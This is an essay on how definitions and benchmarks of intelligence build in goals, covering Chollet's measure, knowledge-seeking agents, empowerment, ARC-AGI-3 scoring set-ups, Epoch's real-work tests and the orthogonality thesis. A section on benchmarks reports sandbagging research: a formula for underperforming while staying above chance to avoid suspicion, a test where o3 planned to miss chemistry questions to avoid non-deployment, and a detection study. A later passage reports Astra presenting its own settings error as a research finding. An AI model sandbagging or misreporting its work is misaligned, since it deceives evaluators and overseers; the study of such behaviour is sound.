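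I = average over tasks T of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)].

The sum runs over the possible courses of training C that bring the system up to the required level, and p(C) is the probability of each. The level itself is θ, and ω is the value of reaching it. The definition also depends on four other ideas:

- **Scope** is the set of tasks over which the formula takes the average. A task is within a system's scope if the system can learn to do it well enough and the evaluator gives it some value.
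- **Priors** (P) are what the system already has at the start, as a fraction of the information in the shortest program that solves the task.
- **Experience** (E) is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, measured against the same program. If a fast learner has got everything it needs after ten steps, the next 90 don't count against it.
- **Generalisation difficulty** (GD) is how much of the solution is still missing, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that did perfectly in training. It runs from 0 to 1.

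Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. In training, the system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits both points is that positive numbers are "true". The test then includes −0.1, which is also "true", so this rule fails. A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearest one would label −0.1 correctly, though it would be longer.

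Two systems with priors of 0.1 might both reach the required level on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, but one needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 0.5. The fraction in the formula is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the faster learner and 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the slower one. If a system already contained the whole solution, its generalisation difficulty would be 0 and the task would add nothing to its score, however well it performed.

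This is a large change from counting success alone, but every task still has a goal, because Chollet defines a task as including a scoring function that rates each response. He acknowledges that both the threshold for solving a task and the value ω are subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, for example, he would give no value to tasks that have nothing to do with human life. Universal intelligence weights each goal by the complexity of its environment, whereas Chollet leaves the weighting to the evaluator. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of a single scale for all intelligence.

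The formula does not require the system to want anything. Chollet implicitly assumes that the system's "goal" is to produce skilled programs, but adds that he does not try to model why it should pursue that goal. A child who could learn the task quickly but would rather look out of the window therefore scores low, as the telegraphist does under universal intelligence.

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), shows how a test can hide the goal from the system while keeping it fixed. Each puzzle gives about three examples of a coloured grid and the grid it turns into. The test-taker must work out the rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, and apply it to a new grid. Nobody states the rule, but only an exactly correct grid counts. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that AI models now score close to the maximum on the original test, which has had successors up to ARC-AGI-3.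 The paper keeps Chollet's sense of skill acquisition but tests whether a model that solves a puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related puzzles. This raises the standard for having learned a rule, but someone still has to choose which reuses count.

### Predicting and finding out

Chollet remarks that a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get the most sweets would be badly prepared for the future. Children also play games and pick up facts that have no obvious use, often out of curiosity. This suggests defining intelligence by how much a system knows or finds out, regardless of what it does with that knowledge.

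In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) accepted that intelligence might be partly "contemplative". But they could not see how to measure intelligence in an agent with no goal-driven behaviour, so they gave every environment a reward and made maximising it the agent's goal.

Schaul and colleagues were right that a measurement needs some output to judge, but this doesn't mean that the system must have a goal of its own. For example, an evaluator can record a program's weather forecasts and later count the errors. The evaluator needs a scoring goal, in this case accuracy, but the program doesn't have to be trying to achieve anything.

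The ideal forecaster in theory is *Solomonoff induction*, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It gives a sequence x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of the program in bits. Short programs therefore count most, as they do in universal intelligence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give the known limit on its errors. If a predictor that already knew the true probabilities would make E errors on average, Solomonoff induction makes at most about E plus some multiple of √E. Where the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors, the extra errors are therefore some multiple of 100.

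Accuracy is a fairly neutral standard, but the evaluator still has to decide what the system should predict and how much each mistake matters. A forecaster that is right about drizzle on 364 days and misses one hurricane has an excellent record if all errors count the same, but not if the hurricane counts for much more, as it would for someone who lives on the coast.

Accuracy also becomes a strange goal once the forecaster can act. An agent whose only goal was to predict correctly could jump into a trap where it would see the same thing for ever, whatever it did, and so never make another mistake. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau gave this example in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), to explain how his own agents differ.

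In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI, the top-scoring agent under universal intelligence, is not fully autonomous because it depends on a "teacher" to define its rewards. He proposed an agent that needs no teacher, whose goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible. The early version worked only in worlds without randomness. In worlds with randomness, it could mistake noise for information, and Orseau told MIRI that it might stare at a detuned television for ever.

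Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this with an agent that maximises expected information gain,

Σ w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ).

Here w(ν) is the probability the agent currently assigns to being in world ν, and ξ is its overall prediction, an average over all the worlds it considers possible. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far the prediction of world ν is from that average.

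In the game with two buttons, the agent starts by giving each world a probability of one half. Pressing red has an expected gain of 1 bit, because it reveals which world the agent is in. After that press, the agent has nothing left to learn, so the expected gain is 0. If the agent could also toss a fair coin, the toss would have an expected gain of 0 from the start, because the odds are even in both worlds. An agent that sought unpredictable observations would value every toss at 1 bit and never stop tossing.

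After its first press, the information-seeking agent knows how to win but has no reason to. If it then presses at random, its average over the two worlds is 0.5, the same as the telegraphist's. A measure based on information gain would give it the highest score and would penalise an ordinary player who kept pressing the winning button while they could still learn something elsewhere.

A knowledge-seeking agent therefore has no teacher, but it still has a goal. In the interview, Orseau called knowledge-seeking a utility function, and *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that in practice these agents differ from an AIXI-type agent only in their utility functions. The agent is designed with its own goal, which nothing it learns will change. Of the attempts to leave the goal out, this one makes the strongest assumptions about the system's goal.

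Making knowledge the agent's goal answers Legg and Hutter's worry that an agent in control of its own reward could give itself the maximum. Orseau argues that an agent can't fake knowledge in this way, because it already knows anything it could plant for itself to discover. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property. If he is right, it is one of the few goals a designer can safely put inside the agent.

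Nobody can run such an agent exactly. Leike and Hutter proved that when the agent looks only a limited distance ahead, a program can repeatedly revise its answer until it settles on a nearly optimal policy. However, no one can generally tell when the program has reached that point.

### Counting what a system can produce

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* drops goals, rewards and environments from its formula. It defines the *intelligence density* of a system S as

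I(S) = log N(S) / C(S),

where N(S) is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce and C(S) is the length of its full description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one is no help in describing the other.

The formula distinguishes working something out from looking it up. A table of all products of two numbers from a set of 100 has 10,000 entries and takes about 70,000 bits. The rules of long multiplication, including the small table that children memorise, take about 800 bits. For these products, the density is about 13.3/70,000 = 0.0002 for the table and 13.3/800 = 0.017 for the rules. The same rules also multiply 100-digit numbers, where their density is about 0.83, and their density keeps growing as the numbers get longer. If a system's density grows without limit, the paper says that it "knows" the subject.

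The paper uses the formula to answer the objection that intelligence requires goals. The formula does leave the goal out, but as a result it can rate a wrong method about as highly as a correct one. For example, a pupil who always forgets to carry adds 27 and 15 and gets 32. His method applies to numbers of any length and is shorter than the correct one, so his density is at least about as high as that of a pupil who adds properly. The paper accepts this kind of result and describes a system that generalises wrongly as "poorly calibrated" but not unintelligent.

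That answer is consistent, but the paper concedes that a source of random noise, whose outputs are all independent, technically meets the criterion too. The paper uses correctness to judge whether a system directs its capacity at a subject. It adds that correctness is always relative to a domain. For example, 1 + 1 = 0 is wrong in ordinary arithmetic but right in some other number systems. Someone therefore has to choose the domain before the measure can distinguish a mathematician from random noise.

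Choosing what counts as a different output raises a similar problem. Most people would treat "a lovely dog" and "an adorable dog" as nearly the same output, but a poet may consider them different. According to the paper, an ideal observer with unlimited computing power would settle such cases. A real evaluator has to decide which differences to count, and that depends on what the outputs are for.

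### Keeping options open

A system that doesn't yet know what it will want tomorrow has a reason to keep many things possible. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv made this idea precise in 2005 with *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Its formula is

𝔈 = max I(A; S′),

where A is the agent's next action or series of actions and S′ is what its sensors then receive. I(A; S′) is the information that they share, and the maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. If chance plays no part, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of different results that the agent can bring about.

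A robot on a tiled floor can stay where it is or move one tile north, south, east or west. In the middle of the room it can reach five tiles in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, which gives about 1.6 bits, and if someone bolts it to the floor, its empowerment is 0. A television showing static doesn't increase the robot's empowerment, because the robot's actions don't affect the static.

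The definition of empowerment does not specify what the robot will use its freedom for. But empowerment depends on the robot's situation as well as its abilities, so a clever agent in a bad situation can have very little of it. A chess champion in handcuffs, for example, has less than a toddler who can move freely. To measure intelligence, an evaluator would have to score how well an agent reaches situations with high empowerment, which would make keeping options open the goal.

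*Causal entropic forces*, which Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed in 2013, rest on a similar idea from physics. A system feels a push towards states from which more varied futures are possible:

F = T · ∇S(X, τ).

S is the entropy, or variety, of the paths that the system could follow from state X over the next τ seconds. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which that variety increases fastest, and T sets how strongly the system is pushed that way. In one simulation, a cart with a hanging pole swung the pole upright and balanced it, although no one had made balancing the goal. An upright pole can fall either way or stay up, so it has more varied futures than a hanging one.

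The formula itself supplies the aim of having more possible futures, and the person who runs the simulation chooses the time horizon τ and which variables count as part of a path. These choices affect empowerment too. If the robot in the middle of the room can take two steps instead of one, it can reach 13 tiles, and a position with few reachable tiles over one step may have the most over twenty.

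A more basic problem is that achieving a goal usually closes options. A chess player who delivers checkmate ends the game and gives up every other move she might have made. The courier has to pick one street, which rules out the others. An agent that cared only about keeping options open would have no reason to use any of them, except to get more. Keeping options open is therefore best understood as another convergent instrumental goal, and a measure based on it has the same weakness as one based on energy. It undervalues systems that pursue a specific goal and give up other possibilities to achieve it.

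### Goals that form as the system does

A courier might take the job for the money, start racing the other riders and end up training for competitions. Neither the company nor the courier chose that last goal at the beginning. The definitions considered so far can be used to test the courier at any one moment, but they don't count the process that led to the new goal as part of intelligence.

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited memory and processing power, and must act before it has considered everything and be ready for tasks nobody planned. A program that sorts names into alphabetical order doesn't qualify, however fast it is, because it has all the knowledge it needs and always does the same thing.

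Wang's definition doesn't mention a goal, but adapting means changing for the better, which requires some standard of what is better. In Wang's system, NARS, people supply some of the goals and the system derives others from the goals it already has. Because the system's knowledge is incomplete, a derived goal may not serve the original one and may even come to compete with it. The definition therefore assumes that the system has goals, but doesn't specify them and allows them to change.

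In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object that Legg and Hutter's definition takes the agent, its environment and its goal as given, and that setting a goal already means having defined a problem. In their view, general intelligence begins earlier, when problems first take shape. They call this process *open-ended intelligence* and find it in evolution, brain development and societies. In this process, many loosely connected parts gradually coordinate until they form a new individual, whose goals and values develop along with it.

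Weinbaum and Veitas give the example of a market. Buyers and sellers haggle at many stalls, and at first the same goods sell for very different prices. As word spreads, the prices converge on one that nobody set but that now guides everyone. This illustrates well how a shared value can form, but the buyers already wanted to pay less and the sellers to earn more. Weinbaum and Veitas would answer that those wants formed in the same way from simpler parts. At the lowest levels, their model requires only that the parts affect one another and change as a result.

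They also consider whether a "universal goal" covering all goals could rescue the usual definition. They reject it as absurd because any series of actions that served some of those goals would work against others. This is a good argument against asking one agent to pursue every goal at once, but it doesn't apply to a measure that tests an agent on one goal at a time, since the agent can make paperclips in one test and get rid of them in the next.

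The proposed measure of open-ended intelligence is

Int(P) = F(I(P), OC(P)),

where P is a population of interacting parts. I(P), its *integration*, is the total entropy of the parts taken separately minus the entropy of the whole, so it rises as the parts come to depend on one another. OC(P), its *operational complexity*, is meant to capture how many distinct behaviours the whole can show. The idea is that intelligence needs a balance, because parts that ignore one another achieve nothing together and parts that all do the same thing are redundant. Weinbaum and Veitas do not specify the function F that is to strike this balance.

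The formula they give for operational complexity also contradicts their description of it. They write that parts which act independently have the highest operational complexity, but the formula averages the information that different groups of parts share, and independent parts share none. If four people each toss their own fair coin, both integration and operational complexity are 0. If all four copy the result of a single toss, integration is 3 bits and operational complexity is 2.

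Weinbaum and Veitas call their formulas preliminary and say it is not entirely clear whether anyone can measure the process in general. They grant that goal-based definitions are much easier to turn into a reliable measure. Even a better formula would need a standard, because calling a balance between integration and variety more intelligent than either extreme is a judgement about what counts as success. But such a standard doesn't require anyone to have a goal in advance.

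The table compares the definitions with universal intelligence on the four assumptions. "Standard" in the second column means any basis for judging success, whether or not someone calls it a goal.

| Definition | Needs a standard of success? | Does the evaluator fix it? | Must the system have its own goal? | Must that goal stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Yes, reward | Yes, through the environments and their weights | No | No |
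| Convergent instrumental goals | Yes, resources, survival and the like | Yes, by deciding which means count | No, though the argument for it starts from systems that do | No |
| Range of reachable goals | Yes, a different one for each goal | Yes, through the list of goals and their weights | Yes, or at least a way to be given one | No, it must be replaceable |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Yes, a scoring function for each task | Yes, along with the value of each task | No | No |
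| Prediction | Yes, accuracy | Yes, by choosing what to predict and how errors count | No | No |
| Knowledge-seeking | Yes, information gained | Yes, by making information the standard | Yes, to gain information | Yes |
| Intelligence density | Not in the formula, but needed to tell knowledge from noise | Yes, by choosing the domain | No | No |
| Empowerment and causal entropic forces | Yes, open options | Yes, by choosing the time horizon and which outcomes count | No | No |
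| Adaptation with insufficient resources | Yes, better adaptation | Only in part, since the system derives goals too | Yes | No |
| Open-ended intelligence | Yes, a balance of integration and variety | Yes, for the measure, but not for the goals that form | No, goals form along with the system | No |

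## How capability benchmarks set the goal in advance

People mostly compare AI models using *benchmarks*, each made up of a standard set of tasks, instructions, a scoring rule and a test set-up. Whoever builds or runs a benchmark puts a goal into each of these parts, and the goals don't always match.

Suppose an examiner asks a translator to put a page of a French novel into English. The page is the task and the request is the instruction. Under the scoring rule, the translator gets a point for every phrase that matches a published translation. The set-up is everything else, such as whether she may use a dictionary and how long she has. If she finds a better phrase than the published one, she has followed the instruction but gets no point for it. Someone who had memorised the published translation would get full marks without knowing any French.

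The examiner influenced the goal at every step. By picking a novel instead of a contract, he made style matter. He told the translator to translate well, but scored her on how closely she matched somebody else's translation. If he also banned dictionaries, he would be testing her memory for vocabulary.

### Ability, understanding and willingness

A test-taker normally gets an answer right only if she is able to, understands what the examiner wants and is willing to provide it. Leaving lucky guesses aside, her chance of success is

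P = a · u · w,

where a is the chance that she is able to answer, u is the chance that she understands the question if she is able to answer it, and w is the chance that she then tries. A pupil with a = 0.9, u = 0.9 and w = 0.5 will average about 40%. So will a pupil who always understands and always tries but has a = 0.4.

Likewise, an AI model trained to refuse questions about poisons gets no points for those questions, however much chemistry it knows. Evaluators can usually spot a refusal, but a deliberately wrong answer is much harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary mistake.

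Take a multiple-choice test with four options per question. A system knows a share k of the answers, deliberately gets a share d of those wrong, and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

k(1 − d) + (1 − k)/4.

On a test where guessing earns 25%, a system that knows 90% of the answers but deliberately gets two thirds of those wrong will score 32.5%, the same as a system that knows only 10% and always does its best. If the first system deliberately missed every answer it knew, it would score 2.5%, and the evaluator would notice a score so far below chance, so it has to get enough answers right to avoid suspicion.

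AI researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. A model could have a reason to sandbag, because developers use capability tests to decide whether to release, restrict or retrain it. In tests that OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research published in September 2025, OpenAI's model o3 found a document saying that models that did too well at chemistry would not be deployed, and then planned to get some chemistry questions wrong. The researchers had designed the situation to provoke such behaviour, so the result shows that a model can sandbag but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

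*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examined how well evaluators could catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to work out which ones. The second team could not do this reliably, partly because a strong model can imitate a weak one. Further training was better at recovering the hidden ability, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models to full performance. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

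An evaluator who wants to measure ability alone must get the test-taker to pursue the goal being scored, at least during the test. Examiners rely on grades, pay or pride to motivate people, and on instructions and training to direct AI models. A model's low score may only mean that its instructions and training did not get it to pursue that goal.

### A game with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, makes understanding the goal part of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small video games, which it calls environments. The foundation published 25 as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition.

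The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. A level ends when the player meets its win condition, but nobody explains what that condition is or what the keys do. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The foundation keeps their working titles secret, in case one gives away the goal, and identifies each game by a four-character code.

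The foundation says that the games test four components of intelligence in agents:

- **Exploration** is getting information by acting, for example by pressing a key to see what moves.
- **Modelling** is turning what the player has seen into an account of how the game works, which it can use to predict what will happen next.
- **Goal-setting** is working out what to aim for without instructions.
- **Planning and execution** is finding a route to that goal, following it and correcting course when something unexpected happens.

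The score combines all four into one number based on how many actions the player uses. If a fairly efficient human needs h actions to finish a level and the AI model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)².

A model that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a model that finishes only the first three levels can score at most 40%. A model can earn a small bonus for beating the human on one level, but the bonus can't make up for levels it doesn't finish.

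ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency only by actions in the game, so a model may reason for an hour before each move without losing a point. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls this an "opinionated decision", given that time, computing power and risk are also resources. The decision is sensible for a test meant to penalise blind trial and error, but it also penalises curiosity. If a player who already knows how to win a 20-action level spends 30 more actions finding out what a purple block does, she scores 16%.

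The foundation tells every model, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It doesn't mention how the model will be scored. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that models don't know the scoring method and can't see their score as they play. After each move, they see only the new grid and the level number. A model that wins every level but takes twice as many actions as the human has achieved the stated goal, yet it scores 25%.

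The human testers had yet another incentive. They received between $115 and $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, which rewarded solving many games and only indirectly rewarded using few actions. Some testers rushed, often giving up on hard games to try more of the easier ones. The foundation left their sessions out of its analysis, saying they seemed to have misinterpreted the incentive. The foundation wanted to know how well people could play, but it paid as much for an easy game as for a hard one, so at least some of these testers may have understood the incentive and skipped hard games to earn more.

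That was a reasonable way to keep low willingness from looking like low ability. AI models don't get the same allowance. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, if a model doesn't produce a full set of outputs, the remaining tasks count as incorrect, whatever the cause.

### Inferring a goal and choosing one

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes goal-setting as identifying "interesting or desirable future states" without explicit instructions, and adds that the agent must rely partly on "its own intrinsic drive". However, the designers wrote a win condition into every level before any agent saw it. An agent that decided to visit every square once, or to keep a pattern because it was symmetrical, would be setting itself a goal in the ordinary sense, but it would score nothing for the level unless it also happened to win.

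Neither the models nor the human testers had to decide what was worth doing. The instruction supplies the goal of winning, so a model only has to find out what winning consists of. The testers received no instructions about particular games, but they had come to a testing centre to solve games and would earn $5 for each one they solved.

Elsewhere the foundation has described the skill more accurately. The same paper also uses the phrase "goal inference", and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), which previewed the benchmark, had called it "goal acquisition". Yet when ARC Prize announced a prize for the best early entries to its 2026 competition, it said the games reward the ability "to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear". An agent that only set its own goals would do badly unless they matched the designers' goals.

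The selection of games made such a match more likely. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, ten per game, and considered a game only if at least two of them solved all of it. If too few succeeded, the developers studied recordings to see where players got stuck, then revised the game. This process would have removed or changed any game whose goal hardly anyone could guess. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent guesses goals that people can guess, which depends partly on sharing their expectations about what a player is supposed to do. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

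The benchmark's designers set the final goal, but a defender of the foundation's description could reply that players set goals of their own on the way to winning. A new player may decide to find out whether the blue square moves, then whether it can pass through walls, without being told to do either. Choosing these instrumental goals well saves actions, which the score rewards. Working out what somebody else wants is also a large part of intelligent behaviour. The benchmark therefore measures more than a test with a stated goal does.

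Goal inference isn't scored separately. An agent that fails a level may have explored too little, misunderstood how the blocks move, guessed the wrong win condition or planned badly, and its score would be the same in each case. A direct test would be to tell half of the agents the win condition and compare the two groups. The difference would show how much having to infer the goal lowers scores.

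Testing whether an agent can choose a goal would be harder. An evaluator could put agents in a world without a win condition and ask judges which agents found something worth doing. But the judges would need a standard for goals, and an agent that cared about something they found dull would score as badly as the telegraphist.

A high score doesn't always require inference either. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying the moves of human players. It would be useless on a game nobody had recorded. This is one reason the foundation keeps most of the games private and leaves scores for the public ones off its official leaderboard.

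### Two set-ups, two scores

At launch in March 2026, no leading AI model scored above 1% on the private games. By November, one had reached 100%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | ARC Prize's own | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's own | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
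| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |

Other companies' models have also come close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, both in November. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the separate competition with 72.56%, in results released on 4 December. Teams build their entries specifically for the competition, so the scores also reflect how much the teams knew about this kind of game.

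The two September scores come from the same model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model in the standard set-up carries forward only the notes it selects. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

OpenAI had pointed out this difference in July, when it examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The test software threw away the model's private reasoning after each move, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again every time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the lost history with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text.

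It is as if a chess player had to leave the hall after every move and send in a substitute with her scoresheet and any notes she had made in the margin. If the team lost, the cause could be that she had written "rook to e1" without explaining why, but a spectator might conclude that she couldn't plan.

Both of Astra's tests used the same games, win conditions and scoring rule. The gap of about 37 points can't mean that Astra was unable to infer the designers' goals, because with the adapter it reached nearly all of them and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Someone who had seen only the standard result could easily have mistaken the effect of losing its earlier reasoning for a weakness in goal inference.

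The gap also depends on how much a model reasons before each move. With the standard set-up, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, while with the adapter it scored at least 98% at both. More reasoning made up for some, but not all, of what the model had lost between moves. It also lowered the cost, because the model finished the games in fewer actions.

The foundation started with a plain set-up because it wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, excluding whatever its developers or other people had added for these particular games. It had seen how large that contribution could be. Researchers at Duke University used only three of the public games to build software that let a model run code to search its own history. The foundation then tested the software with Claude Opus 4.6 on the full public set. The software raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%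 on one game, but the score on another stayed at 0%. The foundation concluded that software designed around a few known games was a poor guide to progress on new ones.

That argument does not apply to the provider adapter in the same way. Remembering earlier reasoning is useful in almost any task. OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products and argues that tests should match how people use the models. The standard set-up still usefully measures how well a model plays when it must decide which of its discoveries to write down, but that is a different goal from winning with its memory intact. ARC Prize now publishes results from both set-ups, which is better than treating either one as the model's true ability.

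### Work without an answer key

In ARC-AGI-3, a program can check whether the player has won. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus thought this mattered for interpreting Astra's success. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result impressive but not proof of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. He expected the model to do best where answers are easy to check and to have many problems with open-ended work.

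Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own employees' work. In an earlier, smaller test, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher gave AI agents some of his regular tasks and judged the results himself. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch later gave six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

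This test also has a scoring rule. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the score is the share of items a model meets on a *rubric*, a list of what Epoch would expect from an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Epoch therefore sets the goal, which is as fixed as in a game. But the rubric describes work that people can use, and deciding whether a piece of work meets it often takes judgement.

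In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Hong and colleagues still consider this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. When asked to design a graphic, Fable 5.1 included too much information despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while a human designer produced a simple chart.

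In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The report looked like research, but the result was mostly about Astra's settings rather than the models the experiment was meant to study. The rubric can be used to record this error, but not to determine whether Astra misunderstood the experiment's purpose or understood it and failed to check its work.

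The November round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. So a model can lead on benchmarks and still fail to meet a particular employer's standard.

Eleven tasks from one organisation is a small sample, and people at another organisation might have preferred the crowded graphic. But *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a wider pattern, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks, and models have improved quickly on them. Kapoor and colleagues also had AI agents carry out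 open-ended research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

Reviewers want a paper to be correct, new and worth reading, but no one has turned "worth reading" into a rule that a program can apply. The lack of such a rule affects training as well as testing. Chollet and colleagues argued that by 2025 AI could reliably automate tasks, provided that the model had seen enough relevant knowledge in training and something could check its attempts and give feedback. If a program can check the answers, developers can let a model try a problem many times and reinforce what works. This is much more expensive when a reviewer has to check each attempt. Models may therefore be better at verifiable tasks partly because developers could state the goal precisely enough to train on it.

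Open-ended tasks may also be harder because they are often longer, need more background knowledge and leave more room for small errors to add up. To separate these causes, an evaluator would need pairs of tasks that are equally long and difficult but differ in how easily someone can check the result.

The boundary between the two kinds of task also moves. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, even though what counts as acceptable is a matter of judgement. Epoch now partly automates that step of its work.

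### Listing abilities instead of goals

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) instead lists what a well-educated adult's mind can do. The list is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which abilities tend to go together in people's test results. The list has ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, several kinds of memory, vision, hearing and speed. Each area is worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

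This list contains no goals, and none of its ten areas is motivation or the ability to choose goals. A system could have all ten abilities and never start anything on its own, so the definition does not assume that an intelligent system wants something.

Testing the abilities reintroduces goals. A test of mathematics needs problems with right answers, and a test of speed needs a task to do quickly. As in any benchmark, the test-taker also has to understand the task and be willing to do it. Giving every area a weight of 10% is also a choice. A concert pianist would probably give hearing more weight, and a proofreader might give it none.

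The list does help decide whether memory belongs to the model, a question ARC-AGI-3 leaves to the choice of set-up. Hendrycks and colleagues count the ability to store new long-term memories as one of the ten areas, and they gave GPT-5 zero for it. They regard giving a model a very long record of past events as a workaround for the missing ability. On that view, a model that won every game by rereading a summary of its earlier moves would have shown that it could reason about the games but would still lack long-term memory.

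## What the orthogonality thesis means by intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues listed ten abilities without mentioning what a system wants. The orthogonality thesis depends on a similar separation between abilities and goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, and proposed that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a brilliant AI might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever.

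### Skill at finding means

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Someone who wants to visit every lighthouse in Scotland and someone who wants to sell insurance there both need to be good with timetables, ferries and weather forecasts. Better planning will help the first see more lighthouses and the second sell more policies, but it gives neither of them a reason to adopt the other's goal.

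Intelligence in this sense is narrower than what some philosophers mean by rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday, although he minds the pain as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no position, because the man could still be excellent at achieving his goals, for example by finding a dentist with a free appointment on Tuesday. Bostrom chose the narrow sense because it is the most useful for predicting what a system would do.

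Bostrom found some support in David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact and still want only paperclips. But Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume, so he described three ways it could hold even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. An AI might have desires strong enough to outweigh those beliefs, it might be highly intelligent without having them, or it might be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs and desires. The third possibility fits badly with his definition of intelligence, which includes means-ends reasoning, since it is hard to see what ends such a system's reasoning would serve.

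He made a similar allowance for objective moral facts. Even if everyone who fully understands such facts must act on them, a superb planner might lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them fully.

### Armstrong's three steps

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complicated to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He thought "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence". He counted an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points.

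Armstrong compared the thesis to Hume's claim that reason and morality are independent, but he set aside the debate over whether objective moral truths exist, because nobody can currently settle it by observation. He argues instead about which systems could exist.

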